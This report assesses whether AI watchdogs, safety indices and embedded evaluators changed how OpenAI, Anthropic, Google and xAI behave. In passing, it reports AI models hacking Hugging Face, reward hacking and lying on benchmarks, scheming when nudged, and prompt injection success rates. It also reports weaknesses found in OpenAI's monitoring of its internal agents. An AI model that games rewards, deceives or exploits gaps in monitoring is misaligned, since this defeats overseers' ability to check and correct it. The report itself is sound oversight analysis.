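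In August OpenAI did much of what its critics had wanted. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models and a hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every training run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that this would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It also said it would change its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared a model Critical for the first time.

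OpenAI attributed these changes to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence of what Astra could do, and it named no watchdog. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards.

The order of events mostly supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest work immediately after the breach, before the public knew about it and could criticise. The gap it closed also differed slightly from the one The Midas Project had identified. OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and had missed some other runs in which models used tools. The breach itself, in which its model hacked an unrelated party, also gave the company plenty of reasons to act without outside pressure.

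The watchdogs may still have affected the decision about Astra. By August several people had publicly asked whether OpenAI's models had crossed a threshold the company had written itself, which made it more awkward for OpenAI to stretch the wording again. Only OpenAI's internal papers could show whether anyone there raised that concern. The Midas Project was right to press the company on autonomy in February, but its warning led to no change that outsiders could see before the breach.

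### Google's seven days and xAI's 50 per cent

In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

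The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a document describing the model and its tests. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, though longer reasoning can also raise scores without a new model. Google did respond to the group, giving it an answer it would not otherwise have had. The model card is not evidence that the group influenced Google, since Google would normally publish one with a new model.

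xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late. The Midas Project had named xAI among the companies that fell short, so it could claim some credit for the second version. But the EU's requirement for such frameworks came into force that same month, which gave xAI a stronger reason to finish.

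The August version set a numerical limit, which most frameworks lack. xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models do.

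A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49 per cent of cases. If xAI worked to get under its limit, the limit had some effect on its conduct, although a model with that rate is hardly more trustworthy than one that lies in 51 per cent of cases. The result may also be a coincidence. By July 2026 the experts grading xAI for the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure linking a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about release.

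No company withdrew its model, admitted a breach or thanked the watchdog in any of the three disputes. Companies avoid admitting breaches that a law such as SB 53 punishes with fines, so the watchdog may have influenced them without getting credit. But The Midas Project can't point to a correction like those CAMERA got from newspapers.

### Three rounds of the Transparency Index

Unlike the disputes, the Transparency Index measures companies repeatedly. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, such as whether the company discloses its data sources or the energy used in training. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately in public.

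| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 100, many of them new |
| Where the answers came from | Researchers' searches | Reports that the companies wrote for the Index | Company reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

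The rise between 2023 and 2024 is the best evidence that any of the six groups has changed something. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) provided the baseline. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to write reports answering the questions, and noted which answers were not already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. During the process, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model, and two other companies made significant changes to their model cards.

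It is hard to attribute these disclosures to other causes, because much of the new information first appeared in documents that companies wrote for the Index. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create training data. But some companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some companies developed internal processes for answering the questions. However, disclosure doesn't necessarily change a company's other practices, since a company can report its energy use without reducing it.

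The average of 58 also made the industry look better than it was, because in 2024 the researchers scored only the companies that sent in a report and left out those that refused. In 2025 they scored 13 companies whether or not they cooperated.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret, because the companies and the questions both changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were newly included, and their scores averaged about 22. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

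New questions can lower a company's score even if it withdraws no information. Suppose a company answers 60 of the 100 questions one year, and the researchers then replace half of them with questions on newer subjects. If the company still answers 30 of the 50 remaining questions but only 15 of the 50 new ones, its score drops to 45. The 2025 edition asks more than before about how companies acquire data and how people use their models, and companies tend to be secretive about both.

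The changes for individual companies are more informative. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. All of them faced the same new questions, so the questions alone can't explain why Meta fell so much further than Google. Refusing to take part doesn't explain it either, since Meta sent a report in 2025 and Anthropic, which hardly fell, did not. So Meta and Mistral almost certainly became more secretive.

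The clearest evidence that disclosure has declined comes from questions that stayed much the same. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers. To measure the trend fairly, a reader could compare scores on only the unchanged questions, for only the companies that took part in both years. This would take fairly little work, since the researchers publish their questions.

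The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses. Their customers may well demand this sort of information, so their scores could reflect a commercial advantage that existed without the Index. The five largest American developers in the Index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one. If so, the Index has discouraged very low scores, which is useful but much less than its researchers hoped for.

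### Grades and participation in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies repeatedly, and the results are no better. Of the eight companies with a grade from the previous edition, four had a lower grade by July 2026, three had the same grade and only Meta had a higher one. Anthropic came first with a C+. The same caution applies as with the Transparency Index, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Some of the changes are also small. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the main table, but the institute still lists it as a C+ elsewhere in the same document.

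The experts' comments on the safety frameworks are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them by comparing the old and new texts. The experts found that Anthropic (in version 3.0 of its policy), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Outside groups valued these promises more than anything else in the frameworks, and the companies weakened or dropped them while more groups were watching than ever before.

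Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, is more hopeful. He told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that five of the nine companies had completed it, after almost no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. Tegmark may have heard this from people inside the companies, but he named no discussion, decision or date that anyone could check.

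Another reason participation is a weak sign of influence is that completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company improves its grade by replying. xAI, which had replied every time since the first edition, did not reply this time. Its grade fell to an F, and there is no sign that this concerned the company.

A company can also find grounds to dismiss the Index. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a cause as much as safe behaviour. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. These criticisms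 don't make the grades wrong, but a company with a poor grade can talk about them instead of its conduct.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan tests the models directly, which avoids the problem of disclosure. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often instructions hidden in a document take over a model. This happened in 94.3 per cent of cases with an open model from Nvidia and 2.3 per cent with Google's best.

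The tracker is only days old, so nobody can say what it has changed. It provides a baseline measurement of conduct that a later test can repeat, which most of the other groups lack. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes it will set off a "race to the top". The company has also stated a target, which is rare among these groups. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the rate of cheating to aim for is "very close to 0%".

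A lower rate next year could mean that a company had made its models more honest, or that it had trained them for this particular test. A rival benchmark, such as CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, would help to tell the two apart. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench results quite different from Gray Swan's. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest, with an 11 per cent probability of cheating, and the next model was at 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model in the ranking did far worse there than on Gray Swan's test. Grok did badly on both. If the next Grok improves on Gray Swan's scenarios but still cheats 78 per cent of the time on CheatBench, xAI has probably trained it for Gray Swan's test.

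Gray Swan has closer ties to the industry than the other groups. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported a competition it ran in 2025 to attack AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's poor result suggests that these ties haven't made Gray Swan's evaluations more lenient, at least in that case. The ties may also make companies more willing to act on the results, since they already work with the people who produce them.

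### OpenAI's subpoenas

In autumn 2025 a representative of OpenAI arrived at Johnston's home with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI wanted every text message and document The Midas Project had about the restructuring, and asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

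Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who was paying for it. Johnston replied that the group had started 19 months earlier, had never taken money from Musk and would have said so if asked. He had been harsher about Musk's company than about OpenAI. A few weeks later he reported that insurance brokers were refusing to cover the group because of the publicity.

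The subpoenas are weak evidence that the groups influenced OpenAI. Large companies don't usually spend lawyers' time on critics who don't matter, and OpenAI evidently thought the groups' contacts with politicians and investors were worth knowing about. But OpenAI was looking for links to Musk, and would have had the same reason to subpoena a group with no influence. The number of recipients also suggests a wide search. The subpoenas concerned the restructuring, so they can't show that the group's work on safety frameworks had any effect. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

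An organisation's hostility to a watchdog isn't reliable evidence that the watchdog influences it. The New York Times and the Washington Post were hostile to the National News Council, which had little effect on either paper. The watchdog targeted by the subpoenas lost time and insurance cover, and other small groups may now think twice before criticising a company with that many lawyers. A donor should help watchdogs cope with retaliation but look elsewhere for evidence of success.

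### The record on each measure

| Measure | Best evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel changes | No departure that anyone has linked to these groups | Nothing to show |
| Reformed standards | xAI completed its framework; OpenAI promised to rewrite its own | Weak, because the EU's law and the Hugging Face breach are better explanations |
| Adoption of the monitor's methods | Companies wrote reports and set up internal processes for the Transparency Index | Real, but limited to disclosure, and fewer companies took part in 2025 |
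| Corrections | No company conceded a breach in the three disputes | Nothing to show |
| Recommendations carried out | No group publishes a rate | Unknown, though fairly easy to find out |
| Laws or sanctions | The Transparency Index's researchers say EU law drew on their work; no known penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex | Some influence on lawmakers is plausible |
| Deterrence | No evidence either way | Nobody has measured it |
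| Reduced harm | No evidence either way | Nobody has measured it |

The easiest missing evidence to collect is whether companies carry out recommendations. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a short list, and several items can be checked with a yes or no. For example, it wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews risks, and it wants DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish whistleblower policies. In the next edition of the Index, the institute could reprint the previous list and mark which items each company had carried out. The results would probably be embarrassing, but they would be a better guide to the Index's influence than the number of surveys returned.

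Stein-Perlman did something similar informally for his site, AI Lab Watch. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compared the two versions. It found that the new one fixed a "deeply confused approach" to preventing misuse but still lacked other things he wanted, such as a commitment to report security incidents. The comparison doesn't show that his criticism caused the changes.

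The groups' own aims explain some of the gaps in the table. When The Midas Project launched its tracker, Johnston said the time had come for companies "to follow through" on their promises. By that standard the group has mostly failed so far, since the promises have become weaker. Gallagher, writing after the disputes of early 2026, emphasises the law more. She wants minimum standards for frameworks, independent checks that companies follow them, and something to stop companies from weakening them when they become inconvenient. The Transparency Index is also meant to help policymakers, journalists, customers and investors, which a watchdog could do without any company acknowledging it.

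Two of the projects have changed course or stalled. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, and a sister site on companies' safety claims two weeks before that. The Future of Life Institute still uses his list of safety research but had to add everything published since. A project that depends on one person can stop when that person gets tired or finds something better to do, which leaves one fewer person reading the companies' documents.

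The Midas Project is now trying to reach the public directly through YouTube videos. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse describes a new job making them, the first of which is about AI researchers who fear human extinction. This is a reasonable response to companies that don't concede breaches and a regulator that won't say whether it is investigating. But the videos have to persuade viewers, who then have to persuade politicians, before companies come under pressure, so the group's influence will be even harder to trace than it is now.

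## What have evaluators with inside access to AI companies changed?

The Midas Project could dispute a sentence in OpenAI's safety policy, but it could not inspect the safeguards that the sentence described. A few evaluators can now inspect such safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic have let them use internal systems and, in some cases, work in the companies' offices. They have found specific weaknesses in how the companies monitor their own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), and the companies say they have fixed many of these weaknesses. But no outsider can yet identify a release that a company delayed because of these evaluators' findings.

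### From finished models to company offices

At first, outside evaluators tested models at the end of development. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Typically the evaluator gives the model tasks for a limited period, then reports what the model could do and whether it misbehaved.

An evaluator who sees only the model has to trust the company about everything else. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" asking whether anything might make the results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence in its findings, but they came from the company it was evaluating.

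Tests just before release also come too late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it, and one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. A model may also behave differently outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is "very difficult" to make sure results tell us much about other settings.

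Apollo Research's interest in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't want, led it to work with inside access to AI companies. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in 2024 it tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. It later worked with OpenAI on versions of models saved during training. As reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. A test of the finished model might detect that habit, but an evaluator has to see the training to learn where it came from. Apollo therefore began calling for outsiders to assess training runs.

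METR gained inside access to AI companies in stages. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and by March 2026 a METR employee had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model unreleased. However, the companies approved which private information METR could publish.

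All of these arrangements might be called independent assessment, but they differ greatly in rigour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the differences clear. A first-level audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies a good deal on what the company supplies. The fourth level is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and depends less on its word. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, so a company could undergo a fourth-level audit and ignore all its findings.

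### Two exercises at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they used AI agents to read most of it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even so, the public learned much more about the attack from their report than it otherwise would have, including that hundreds of agents had eventually taken part in it.

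In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. Some could have left agents' activity unmonitored, and another concerned the limits on what agents are allowed to do.

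They also estimated that between 75 and 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

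OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators said they had not verified this, so OpenAI has reported the fixes but nobody outside the company has confirmed them. "Production safeguards" may also leave out some of what the evaluators found. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while they were testing it, so some of the weaknesses might have disappeared without their work.

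### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies, along with Google, Meta and others, signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

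Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps this team separate even from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

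Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers with different terms, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

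OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying AI agents' behaviour, has a six-week pilot from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

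| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
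| What the company can remove | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | That it thinks a redaction is excessive | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

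*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least ask the company about them.

Under unusual terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. That gives OpenAI a small reason not to refuse, but readers won't know what the employee said.

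OpenAI defends the limits partly by saying that embedded assessment is new. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said there were no standards for it and that OpenAI expected "to deepen these relationships over time", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. AI companies also fear that evaluators' staff might carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators also get attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

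Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the assessors' staff in many cases and can choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests on terms that the assessors published. The magazine also noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

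Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to. He also thinks OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, which is hard to dispute. It is less clear that nobody was forcing OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week over what it called 80 "loss of control" incidents, and OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord.

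The Apollo and Transluce pilots look like first-level audits on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, since each covers selected systems for a fixed time. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the second level, but it still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which someone determined to deceive the evaluators could abuse.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood team.

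Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still do because IT staff had failed to remove access she once had for work.

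OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an internal memo agreed "strongly" with the recommendations in a letter the three had written to the company's safety leadership. OpenAI's research leaders denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

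The dismissals could discourage staff from helping evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe. Balesni, who is hardly a neutral witness, reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to break with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

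The November terms might add to the problem. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about being next is unlikely to approach Apollo. Assessors could look for this effect by publishing how many people they asked to interview, how many agreed and how many came forward unprompted. Low numbers would be ambiguous, because staff may have nothing to report, but a fall after October at a company with a growing number of assessors would be a bad sign. We would learn more if an assessor ran an anonymous staff survey at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

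Someone who simply counted departures could record the dismissals as the investigation's impact. If the dismissals were connected to the evaluators' work at all, they probably made that work harder.

### Money, hiring and access

Evaluators have avoided some of the financial dependence that compromised the auditors in Gujarat. METR took no payment for its review of the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months to fund work including risk assessments and incident investigations. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

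An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company can still depend on it for access, which donors can't provide. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which evaluators to let in, and either could decline to renew an arrangement after a hostile report. Losing access would hurt an evaluator that has built its staff, methods and reputation around it.

More money may not quickly produce many more evaluators, either. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR and AI companies often want to hire the same people, and Barnes once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Evaluators can therefore face the same conflict of interest as credit analysts who hope to work for a company they rate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*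 includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods meant to address this sort of problem.

Goodfire differs from OpenAI's other three assessors because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is acting mainly as a supplier, so its results shouldn't count as evidence that independent scrutiny changes companies.

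### Which changes can be traced to an evaluator?

Fixes to monitoring systems are the best evidence so far that these evaluators have changed companies. At Anthropic, METR's three-week exercise found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR (2026) reported that some had since been patched. OpenAI says it patched all the weaknesses evaluators found in its production safeguards. It is easier to credit an evaluator with a fix like this than with a new policy. If a company did not know about a weakness and repaired it after the evaluator reported it, a lawsuit or a competitor is unlikely to have prompted the repair. But the company might have found the weakness later itself, so the evaluator may only have made the repair happen sooner.

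It is less clear whether these evaluators have delayed any releases. METR published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the companies released both models. OpenAI paused some training in August after the breach, and again in late September after a series of incidents with its agents, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*. The METR and Redwood investigation may have influenced either decision by making the breach look worse, but nobody has shown that it did.

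Evaluators have had some effect on companies' written conclusions, or at least on the arguments for them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests.

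METR published two reviews, one of the report as received and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR still thought the report failed to support its conclusion. The visible effect was therefore on how Anthropic presented the evidence, while the conclusion stayed the same. A larger survey with finer options in Anthropic's August report, as METR had recommended, would be a better sign of influence. METR reviewed that report in November, so anyone can compare the two surveys and METR's two sets of criticisms.

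The November review has also had an effect outside the company, though so far only in how people have reacted. NPR reports that the review's findings about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern in the field, and that some people called for new regulation.

Evaluators also seem to have changed the terms of their own access. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open during negotiations. On 14 October METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced terms that let METR publish without a veto and dispute redactions in public. Anthropic must have agreed to these before the proposal appeared, so the negotiations probably mattered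 more than the publicity. OpenAI didn't let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions in the summer, but it will let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Anthropic's example, the White House accord and public criticism may all have contributed to that improvement.

### What the published reports would need to contain

Readers could judge much more if each report listed the evaluator's findings, even in vague terms. A company can reasonably keep the details of a security weakness secret. It has less reason to hide how many weaknesses the evaluator found, how serious they were, when it was told about them, and how many it has fixed, disputes or is still working on. METR did something similar in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for the gpt-oss models together with OpenAI's follow-up.

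The evaluator should then test the fixes, though it needn't test all of them. If a company says it has fixed ten weaknesses but three of the fixes don't work, an evaluator who retests five at random will miss all three bad fixes only about one time in 12. The company should not know in advance which fixes the evaluator will retest.

To judge whether its findings changed a release, an evaluator needs to know what the company planned before hearing them. The company could give the evaluator its planned release date and provisional risk assessment at the start, and the evaluator could publish them afterwards with the final versions. If a release slipped by three weeks after a serious finding, the published dates would show the delay but not the reason, which an embedded assessor could look for in internal papers. Assessors at OpenAI lack access to Slack, so they can't see what staff say there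 about the models or whether anyone discusses their findings.

Outsiders also need to know how much redactions distort what they read. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted version and assessed the redaction decisions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Neither practice puts much burden on a company unless it is hiding something.

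Finally, the evaluator should repeat its measurements. METR's planned second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring could show whether the share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring has grown. But the first estimate was so wide that a new figure of 90 per cent could mean a large rise from 75 or a small fall from 94. To measure the change, METR would need to apply one method to records from both dates, and OpenAI would have to keep those records and agree to share them.

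## What would show that legally required audits of AI companies work?

Evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them, and either company could end the arrangement. A law can remove that choice. Illinois will require the leading AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, but only from January 2028, so there are no results yet. Two older laws already require companies to pay for outside audits and publish the results, one covering hiring software in New York City and the other covering the largest online platforms in the European Union.

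### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to New York employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor compare each year how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, post a summary on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure.

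In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from only 13.

We can't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring. When an outsider finds no audit, the employer may have no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

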